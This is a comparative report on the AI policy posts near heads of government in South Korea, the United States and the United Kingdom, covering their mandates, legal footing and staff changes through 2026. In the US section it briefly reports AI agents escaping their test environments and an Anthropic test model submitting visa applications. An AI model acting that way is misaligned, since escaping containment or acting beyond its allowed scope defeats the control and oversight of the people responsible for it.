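# South Korea's Presidential AI Secretary Compared with AI Posts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan

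## South Korea: a senior secretary inside the president's office

Several governments now have a person or body responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) policy close to the head of government, mostly for practical reasons. AI policy affects research funding, industry, energy, defence, privacy and public services, each of which belongs to a ministry with its own budget and priorities. Someone at the centre can settle disputes between ministries and be the one person the president or prime minister asks about AI. South Korea created such a post in June 2025, the Presidential Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning ("senior secretary"). Its nearest counterparts are the White House science office and the "AI czar" in the United States, the prime minister's AI adviser and the AI minister in the United Kingdom, and the AI Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet-level body, in Japan.

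The comparison uses three criteria, because a post's title is a poor guide to what its holder can do. *Mandate* means the subjects and tasks that a government formally assigns to the post. *Authority* means what the holder can make others do through law, control of money or access to the head of government. *Placement* means where the post sits in government and who the holder reports to. Authority also includes the post's legal basis, because a post based on a statute is harder to abolish than one based on a president's decision. It includes accountability to the legislature as well, because a holder who must answer lawmakers' questions has to defend decisions in public.

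### The post and its legal footing

President Lee Jae-myung took office in early June 2025 and reorganised his staff within days. On 6 June he made Kim Yong-beom, a former vice finance minister, his chief of staff for policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Announces Organizational Restructuring and First Round of Appointments*. On 15 June Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver, to the new post of senior secretary for AI. The Korea Times (2025) reported that no earlier senior secretary had been responsible for AI infrastructure and investment, and that Ha would report to the chief of staff for policy. The post is therefore placed inside the president's office, but with one official between Ha and the president.

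The post had a forerunner of sorts. The office of Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, decided to bring back a senior secretary for science and technology six years after an earlier administration scrapped the job, according to a Daum News report from the time, *Presidential office to revive senior science secretary post*.

The AI post is broader than that one, and its goals are more political. Ha's brief covered making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, attracting 100 trillion won in AI investment and setting up a national AI computing centre, according to *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* in The Asia Business Daily.

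The mandate also extends well beyond AI. The senior secretary oversees separate secretaries for national AI policy, for science and technology research, for population policy, and for climate, environment and energy, according to 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다 [정종오의 질문과답]*. The holder therefore advises the president on falling birth rates and carbon emissions as well as chips and language models.

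The Government Organization Act provides for a presidential secretariat, but a presidential decree sets its structure, so a president can add or drop a senior secretary without a vote in the National Assembly. Senior secretaries rank with vice ministers. The Assembly holds confirmation hearings for ministers but not for presidential secretaries, though its House Steering Committee audits the secretariat each year and can call senior secretaries to appear. Outside the Assembly, a civic group sued for the secretariat's internal operating rules in a dispute that began under Yoon. It won at all three levels of court, but the office still had not released the rules when the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported the final ruling.

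In practice, lawmakers put their questions about AI spending to the science minister. On 6 October 2026, governing-party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee asked the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, whether the government was pressing only the accelerator on AI. The government planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, over 200 times the 27.4 billion won planned for safety and trust, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Bae's ministry promised to announce safety measures in December.

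### Who coordinates, who plans, who runs the programmes

Two bodies larger than the senior secretary's office also work on AI policy. The president chairs the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (National AI Strategy Council), and a standing vice chair of ministerial rank runs it. The other body is the Ministry of Science and ICT (Science Ministry), whose head is also a deputy prime minister.

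The council began under a decree and now has a statutory basis. Presidential Decree No. 35735, which Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* dates to 4 September 2025, replaced the rules of an earlier, weaker committee. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), membership rose from 45 to 50 and the number of vice chairs from one to three, and the vice chair from outside government now works full time. The council also became responsible for drawing up long-term national strategy, coordinating AI policies and projects between ministries, and checking whether ministries carry them out.

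Lawmakers then amended the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, in December 2025. The changes to the council took effect on 22 January 2026 (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). Article 7 of the act covers the council and Article 8 its functions (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). A future president would need the Assembly's approval to abolish the council, but not to abolish the senior secretary's post.

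The senior secretary has one formal role in this system, as chair of the meeting of chief AI officers. Each ministry names one, usually at vice-ministerial rank, and the group discussed the draft national action plan in 2025, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The senior secretary therefore chairs officials of equal rank who answer to their own ministers, and any influence over them probably comes from working for the president.

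The Science Ministry controls most of the practical resources for carrying out AI policy. It runs the project to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), buys graphics processors, and is responsible for the computing centre and research programmes.

When the president refilled the vacant posts on 30 August 2026, *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, described a clear division of labour: the senior secretary would coordinate ministries and their priorities, the council would work out longer-term strategy with industry and universities, and the Science Ministry would run the programmes.

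Other accounts from the same weeks divide the work somewhat differently. Jie (2026), in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, wrote that Ha, by then the council's new vice chair, told reporters on 31 August that the presidential office would concentrate on long-term planning and on monitoring how policy was carried out. This account assigns long-term planning to the president's staff instead of the council. Three weeks later, 김 (2026), in *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축*, described Ha's council as coordinating work across ministries, and the senior secretary as connecting national strategy to industry and public services and supporting cooperation within government.

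The confusion comes partly from the rules, which make coordination between ministries one of the council's formal functions, although people also expect the senior secretary to do it. Digital Today pointed out that the science minister does some of it too, by chairing meetings of ministers whose work involves science and technology.

People in the industry worry that, where the boundaries are unclear, several organisations may review the same project and a decision may need more steps, 장 wrote. The risk grows if the council gets into the details of projects or the president's staff get into their execution. An early example came within a day, at the press conference on 31 August. Ha said it was time to review whether the foundation model project, which the Science Ministry runs, was still viable, and suggested that the council's experts could find its shortcomings (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy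 chief warns of export control risks*). He still argued for Korean models, citing the export control that the United States had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. A review by an outside body may well be useful, but it is also the sort of involvement in a ministry's programme that worried the industry.

The first argument for the split is that the programmes need several ministries, and no single ministry can order the others to take part. The Science Ministry can supply models and computing power for a public AI service, but the interior ministry has to change how government offices deal with citizens. Projects in factories need the industry ministry, companies and local governments. One industry source also told 장 that the three people's backgrounds fit their jobs: the new senior secretary, Lee Hae-min, had worked at Google and written AI legislation, Ha knew industry and policy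 design, and Bae had run research and large projects. This second argument depends on who holds the posts in 2026, so it would be much weaker after the next change of personnel, and changes have been frequent.

At a round table on 28 May 2026, before the reshuffle, experts rated the government's first year of AI policy positively but called for a new definition of the "control tower" role, according to *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야* (박, 2026).

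### Four months without a senior secretary

The post was vacant from the end of April to the end of August 2026, which allows a rough test of how much depended on it. President Lee approved Ha's resignation on 28 April so that Ha could stand for the governing Democratic Party in a parliamentary by-election in Busan on 3 June, which Ha lost. On 6 May the party also chose Lim Moon-young, the council's standing vice chair, as a candidate in Gwangju, where Lim won.

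| Date in 2026 | Senior secretary | Standing vice chair of the council | Science minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Ha Jung-woo | Lim Moon-young | Bae Kyung-hoon |
| 15 May | vacant | vacant, with Bae filling in | Bae Kyung-hoon |
| 1 September | Lee Hae-min | Ha Jung-woo | Bae Kyung-hoon |

Bae took over much of the work. *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단* (이, 2026) reported that Bae, already one of the council's part-time vice chairs, began running it on 14 May. The steering committee kept meeting every two weeks. At the first meeting under Bae, members checked ministries' first-quarter progress on the action plan, looked at proposals for new AI projects in the 2027 budget, and discussed how to score ministries on AI in the government's annual performance review. They also planned to look for duplicate spending.

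This kept the council working but made it somewhat less independent, because Bae now led both the council, which checked the ministries, and the ministry with the largest AI programmes. When Ha left, Digital Today had quoted an industry source as saying that Bae's role would be extremely important, but that he could not fully replace the senior secretary within the structure of government.

On 21 July the Science Ministry set out "AI for Everyone", a plan to give all citizens free access to essential AI services. The services would be built mainly on Korean models, with foreign models allowed only where Korean ones could not do the job. A general chatbot and AI agents for public services would come in 2026, and personal assistants for tasks such as managing money and planning retirement would follow from 2027. Companies that joined would get access to government-funded graphics processors.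 In return they would have to keep the essential functions free even after that computing power ran out, though they could earn money from premium features.

Kim Yong-beom, the chief of staff for policy and the senior secretary's superior, made the political argument for the plan. In a Facebook post on the same day, he wrote that access to AI should count as a basic right and that the state should help the market over barriers and "then step back" (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential aide says*). The ministry designed and announced the programme, and one of its officials, Gong Jin-ho, explained the details at the briefing.

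In September the ministry proposed 250 billion won for 2027 to support consortia involving Kakao, KT and SK Telecom, including 170 billion for the use of graphics processors, 김 reported. Kim Kyung-man, the official in charge, said each consortium's share would depend on how many people used its service and how actively. On 21 September the ministry seconded him to lead the council's support staff, which may help the two bodies work together.

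The vacancy therefore did not stop a large programme from moving, though its other effects are harder to tell. By 6 August the senior secretary's post had been empty for 100 days, and 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, described growing concern in industry and universities that the long absence was bad for policy and for projects abroad. But the same article listed work that had gone ahead, including the start of construction on the national computing centre. The council's planned meeting with Anthropic was a more definite loss. It fell through in May, according to a ZDNet Korea headline linked from 이's article, but the headline attributed this to Lim's absence, not Ha's.

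Finding a successor took time for reasons that had little to do with the work. *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* (장, 2026) reported in June that the presidential office had in effect chosen Lee Ki-hyuk, who managed start-up programmes at Amazon Web Services in South Korea. Critics saw a possible conflict of interest in giving the job to someone from a foreign cloud company while the government was promoting domestic models and infrastructure, and Lee was never appointed.

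The evidence suggests that programmes can run without a senior secretary for some months if a strong science minister and a chief of staff for policy are in place. The vacancy probably made disputes between ministries harder to resolve, but newspapers rarely report such disputes. 장 reported that the Science Ministry took on much of the coordination as well as execution while the post was vacant.

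### Lee Hae-min and the subjects beyond AI

On 30 August the president named Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, as senior secretary and brought Ha back as the council's vice chair. Ha now outranks the holder of his old job. The reporting line did not change, because Kim Yong-beom stayed on as chief of staff for policy. Hwang (2026) noted in *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up* that Kim stayed despite a continuing debate about his record.

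On the same day, the president also created the post of adviser for "mega-projects" and chose Lee Won-ju, an energy official, to fill it. MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026) counted it among the posts that oversee AI policy. With the adviser handling large energy and industrial projects, the senior secretary should have more time for coordination, but will also have to coordinate with the adviser.

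The appointment revived an objection to the post itself. In a column on 31 August, 정 argued that the government gives AI such priority that the science, population and climate staff seem to exist to serve it. He wrote that basic research needs a ten-year view and that population decline and climate change are already urgent, but that a president with a five-year term has reason to prefer visible results. He gave no budget or staffing figures for the senior secretary's office, so the column shows a risk more than a measured loss. Still, Lee Hae-min's statement on taking the job gives the objection some support. In it, Lee spoke of raising the nation's strength through AI and promised a "control tower" for national AI strategy.

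Lee had sat on the Assembly committee that questions the Science Ministry and had worked on the AI Basic Act and a law on AI data centres. Some in the industry feared that the Assembly would lose this expertise just when it had to write follow-up laws.

Lee's record is short so far. On 2 October, a month after taking office, Lee chaired the meeting of chief AI officers for the first time, at the group's fifth meeting. Fourteen bodies of vice-ministerial rank had joined, raising the number of agencies from 28 to 42, according to 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*. The agenda included preparations for the launch of "AI for Everyone" and a request from the interior ministry for help with a government-wide data system. Lee told the officers that barriers between ministries slow good policies, and promised to solve problems instead of just hearing reports. The larger membership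 widens the senior secretary's reach but gives the chair no new power over the agencies.

Lee's staff has also changed. Kim Woo-chang, the secretary for national AI policy, left on 1 November to return to academia. Lee Ji-su, a former Samsung Electronics executive who had worked on its Bixby voice assistant, replaced him the next day (문, 2026, *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명*).

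## The United States: a statutory science office and a changing AI czar

The United States has two kinds of post for AI policy. A statute establishes the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and the Senate must confirm its director. "AI czar" is an informal name for the person a president puts in charge of AI policy across agencies, and a president can create, redefine or drop the job at will. Since early 2025 OSTP has had one director, while the czar's work has passed from a venture capitalist to the White House chief of staff and then, at least in part, to the head of the intelligence agencies.

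### OSTP: advice and coordination under a statute

Congress founded the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) with the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976, three years after President Nixon abolished an earlier White House science office. OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff bodies that serve the president directly. Its director advises the president on science and technology and helps the White House Office of Management and Budget review agencies' planned research spending.

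The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also requires the director to maintain an office that acts as the government's point of contact for its AI research programmes, and to co-chair a committee of agencies. The other chair rotates among the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The committee writes a strategic plan for federal AI research and proposes a coordinated budget for it.

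OSTP cannot regulate companies. It has no power to order a developer to test a model, fine a developer or take a product off the market. It also doesn't control agencies' money, because the budget office decides what goes into the president's request and Congress decides what each agency gets. OSTP's own budget was only about $8 million for 2024. A director who wants a department to change course has to persuade the department, or persuade the president to insist on the change.

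Michael Kratsios is the director, according to the most recent reports, from autumn 2026. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. He is also assistant to the president for science and technology, a staff title that needs no Senate vote. The title gives him direct access to the president, whereas the Korean senior secretary reports through a chief of staff for policy.

President Trump has assigned AI work to OSTP's head under the staff title of assistant for science and technology. On 29 September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. The legal definition stayed the same for the time being, and the assistant could only propose a new one, with 60 days to send the wording to Congress, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

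### David Sacks, a part-time czar

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks had no department and could not issue rules. His authority came from access to Trump and from executive orders that assigned him particular tasks jointly with other officials. In January 2025 Trump ordered Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser to write an AI action plan, which the White House published that July. In December 2025 he ordered Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law to override state laws on AI.

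Sacks worked as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365. This let him remain a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for digital assets and one for AI. It argued that he had sold or was selling his main holdings, and that the rest were too small to affect his work. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict.

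The arrangement brought in someone who knew the industry and would probably not have left his firm for a full-time job. But besides the ethics problem, it also limited the number of days he could work. In March 2026 Sacks said he had used up his days and gave up the role. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. He also has a seat on the White House's new AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

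### Susie Wiles and the measures of June 2026

Trump did not name another czar for about six months, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated AI policy instead. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" over an eight-month period in which she directed the work of the many departments and agencies involved. Wiles had no special legal power over AI, but a chief of staff has a large say in which people and papers reach the president, which gives agencies a good reason to bring their disputes to that office.

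On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for checking the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release. He had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier, worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Commerce Department runs the system and by October had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sources told Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

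In the same month the government also placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model that Ha Jung-woo later cited in Seoul. The order very probably came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can add a technology to a published control list or notify a single company in writing that it needs a licence. The act exempts these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

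The power covers only transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and its use must serve national security or foreign policy. It gives the bureau no general authority over how safely a company trains or uses a model in the United States. Within those limits, the bureau can act without the company's agreement. It also did not need an AI czar to act in June, when nobody held that role.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

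Trump filled the gap on 4 October 2026, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on his social media platform and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton kept his intelligence job, although officials had discussed before the announcement whether he should, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the head of the country's spy agencies would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

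Clayton has a stronger position in government than Sacks had, with a full-time office, a large staff and Senate confirmation. But the Senate confirmed him to oversee intelligence, and that job gives him no power to direct AI companies or the departments that deal with them.

The force has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government", wrote Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump's post tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It also handles the government's contacts with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations.

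The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day reporting period, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It must report by 12 February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

News reports disagreed about who leads the force with Clayton. Ruberry named Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its heads, while Curi called Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, a co-chair. Stan (2026) gave a later and more specific account in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reporting after the first meeting that Clayton chairs the force and that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is "a vice chair". Trump named all four as leaders, so the force most likely has one chair and three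 deputies, though only Michael's title is certain.

| Leader | Main job | Work in the force | Power over AI companies from the main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the force and co-leads its group on the voluntary accord | None directly |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Builds a system for companies to report incidents | Influence as a customer |
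| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | One of the four leaders | Can demand documents and take action against deceptive practices |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Consults the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries | None |

Only Ferguson can use legal powers directly against AI companies. By early October he had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Companies may be less open with the coordinating body he helps lead while he is investigating them.

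The other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure, has no part in the project. This omission is odd because the task force deals with infrastructure operators.

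Kratsios is not among the four leaders either, and OSTP mainly supplies advice. The force commissioned a report on AI risk from the council of advisers that Kratsios and Sacks began co-leading in March. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Sacks will therefore probably help shape both the evidence and the recommendations based on it.

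This matters because the members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, Curi reported. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Curi's sources expected Clayton to bring the two camps together, much as an intelligence director does with rival agencies. But the chair of the force has no equivalent to an intelligence director's partial statutory control over those agencies' budgets.

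Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it, because the rules could quickly go out of date and have unintended effects. He thought AI regulation might end up divided among existing agencies. His argument about outdated rules is fairly strong against technical thresholds, which can become obsolete within a year, but weaker against simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the government, that would still make sense after the technology had changed. The force is asking companies to report such incidents, though no law requires it.

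### Departures in November

Susie Wiles, the chief of staff to whom the force reported, left the post a month after the force began. On 6 November Trump announced that her deputy, Stephen Miller, would replace her from 9 November, according to The White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). Wiles moved to what Trump called his "Political Operation". Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that the change came days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

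Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was the next to leave. He had helped shape the June order and was leading the accord group with Clayton. Otto (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, that he was leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was expected to take an acting role in his office. Cairncross's policy chief had joined OpenAI in October.

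The Information described the result as a "void" on AI and cyber policy that the White House was moving to fill. As of early December 2026, there is no good public evidence that either Miller or Clayton has taken on all of Wiles's work. In his October post, Trump had the force report to him and his chief of staff, so on paper it now reports to Miller. Clayton has the title of czar and could take over more of the daily coordination, but he also runs the intelligence agencies and does not control access to the president.

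### The accord of 29 September 2026

The force's main practical work so far has been setting dates for an agreement that predates it. On 29 September Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of safety commitments with no timetable or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

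In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Michael then got the job of building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But according to a White House account that Stan cited, the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the warning carried no new penalty.

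On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This is a real improvement on a page without dates, and the force achieved it in about two months, far faster than Congress usually passes a law. But companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without an agreed standard to check against. Companies may also choose auditors who suit them.

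The companies made these commitments voluntarily. The force could not make Microsoft or Amazon join, and it cannot require a company to use a particular auditor or stop the release of a model that fails an audit. If a company misses the December date, the force can complain publicly or take the matter to Trump.

Kupor and other officials believe that audits will have more effect than this suggests. They argue that a company that reports audit results to its board takes on serious obligations under securities law that could rival ordinary government oversight. The argument has some merit, since directors who know about a problem find it harder to ignore. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company could describe a dangerous model accurately and still release it. The FTC can also act indirectly by treating a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.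 In both cases, a regulator or court holds the legal power under an existing statute, and the force supplies only the promise.

The export control on Mythos 5 imposed a licence requirement that Anthropic was legally bound to follow, whereas Microsoft and Amazon could lawfully refuse the accord. The force could recommend in its February report that Congress give some agency comparable powers over safety. Trump has so far rejected new regulation, as Otto noted, and Kupor said in October that it was too early to know what the force would recommend.

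## The United Kingdom: a prime minister's adviser and a departmental minister

The United Kingdom has an AI adviser, who works for the prime minister, and a minister for AI, who answers to Parliament. Both jobs changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI, along with the job of technology secretary, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. He kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and promoted him. The adviser's post fell vacant at the end of September, and the government does not appear to have filled it by early December.

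| Post | End of January 2025 | 1 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Technology secretary | Peter Kyle | Liz Kendall | abolished |
| AI minister | Feryal Clark | Kanishka Narayan | Kanishka Narayan |
| Prime minister's AI adviser | Matt Clifford | Jade Leung | vacant |

### The adviser

No statute creates the adviser's post, so each prime minister decides whether to have one and what it covers. A prime minister can hire the adviser as a special adviser (a political appointee), as an ordinary civil servant or through a direct ministerial appointment. Each route has its own rules on pay and outside interests.

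The two holders so far have done the job in very different ways. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. He continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, so he cannot have advised Starmer full-time. He left the adviser role for family reasons in the summer of 2025, after about six months.

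Jade Leung, his successor, came from inside government. She was also chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, and both roles were full-time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She could therefore draw on the institute's researchers. She also stayed on when Burnham took over, which suggests she was not a special adviser, because their contracts end when the minister who hired them leaves. The Cabinet Office did not mention the adviser's salary, length of term or staff when it announced her departure.

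It did describe her work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. Narayan credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government helps data centre developers get planning permission and electricity. Ministers are generous with credit when colleagues leave, so this is better evidence of what she worked on than of how much she decided.

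Leung stepped back because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. On 22 October Burnham was still looking for a replacement, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited The Guardian. The new adviser would help prepare for AI's effect on jobs, especially those of new graduates, and advise on the most advanced models and on AI in public services.

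The prime minister has other sources of advice in the meantime. In late November, Burnham himself questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the AI Security Institute briefed him on growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### The minister, before and after DSIT

Until July 2026 the AI minister was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest rank of minister, in DSIT. Feryal Clark held the job from 2024 to 2025. Clark's responsibilities included the AI Security Institute, AI regulation, AI opportunities and a review of large-scale computing, according to the post's official page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*. Clark was also responsible for cybersecurity, digital identity and the Intellectual Property Office. Narayan joined DSIT at the same rank in September 2025.

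The technology secretary headed the department and could overrule the AI minister. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", and a junior minister exercises them in that person's name. A junior AI minister who disagreed with another department therefore needed the technology secretary to argue the case in Cabinet.

Narayan now attends Cabinet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, described this as a seat at the cabinet table, but Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, pointed out that Narayan is not a full cabinet minister. He is a minister of state, one rank above his previous post, and serves jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

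Three departments now do the work that DSIT did. The table combines the portfolio on the minister's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, with the changes described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and in Ball's article.

| Department | Senior minister | AI and related work | In Narayan's portfolio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh | AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute, AI in the public sector | Yes |
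| BIST | Jonathan Reynolds | AI policy, Growth Zones, public computing for researchers, semiconductors, robotics, use of AI by businesses | Yes |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Online safety, oversight of the regulator Ofcom, the Government Digital Service, the government's AI incubator | No |

The government justified the change by arguing that technology is the foundation of every industry and public service, so it should not have its own department. DSIT also had weaknesses. Ball reported that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

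Ball objected mainly that AI policy had become the most fragmented part of technology policy. A week after the change, he found it unclear how much of it the AI minister would oversee from day to day. The portfolio published since then gives Narayan nearly all the AI work in two of the three departments, which resolves much of this concern. The arrangement is weakest in the public sector, where Narayan is responsible for getting government bodies to use AI, but Nandy's department has the digital service and the incubator, where many of the people who build AI tools work.

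The AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy, has several leaders. Narayan leads it, and it reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. A senior official, Ollie Ilott, will also "lead" it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott most likely manages the staff while Narayan makes the political decisions. But Vallance can go to Burnham without going through Narayan, and a new adviser will probably be able to do the same, so the minister in charge of AI may not be the person the prime minister listens to most.

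### Powers that belong to others

Neither the adviser nor the AI minister controls the money. The Treasury sets departments' budgets, and the senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for how the money is spent. The autumn 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Narayan can argue for such funding, but the chancellor decides whether to provide it.

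Regulators handle enforcement. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The data protection regulator can fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. Ministers influence regulators through legislation and general priorities but do not decide individual cases. The AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, tests models with the agreement of the companies that make them. In November, Burnham asked AI companies to be more open about risks and offered the institute's help with evaluations.

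Disputes between departments go to Cabinet or one of its committees, whose decisions bind all ministers. On 30 November Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. It could be the most useful part of the new structure because it can settle disputes between the three departments that share responsibility for AI, but it has no record yet.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

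The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is the clearest example of how adviser and department divided the work. It began in DSIT in July 2024, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked Clifford to work out how the country could use AI to improve growth and public services. Clifford, who was not yet the prime minister's adviser, reported to Kyle, and DSIT set up a unit of officials to support the work.

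Clifford's plan made 50 recommendations, including at least twenty times more public computing power for AI research by 2030, the Growth Zones, and a National Data Library to open up public data to researchers and companies. The government published its response with the plan on 13 January 2025 and agreed to all 50, a few only in part. Starmer announced the plan in a speech and made Clifford his adviser to help carry it out.

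From then on, the work depended on people with budgets and legal powers. DSIT ran the competition for Growth Zones and bought computing power. The Treasury set aside £2 billion for the plan in the June 2025 spending review. Data centres also needed planning permission and grid connections, which neither DSIT nor the adviser could grant. Clifford left that summer, before most of the construction had started.

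The adviser therefore mainly chose the recommendations and won the prime minister's support for them. This still gave the adviser a lot of influence, because ministers quickly accepted almost everything Clifford proposed. But the two roles overlapped somewhat, as Narayan's praise for Leung's work on the Growth Zones shows.

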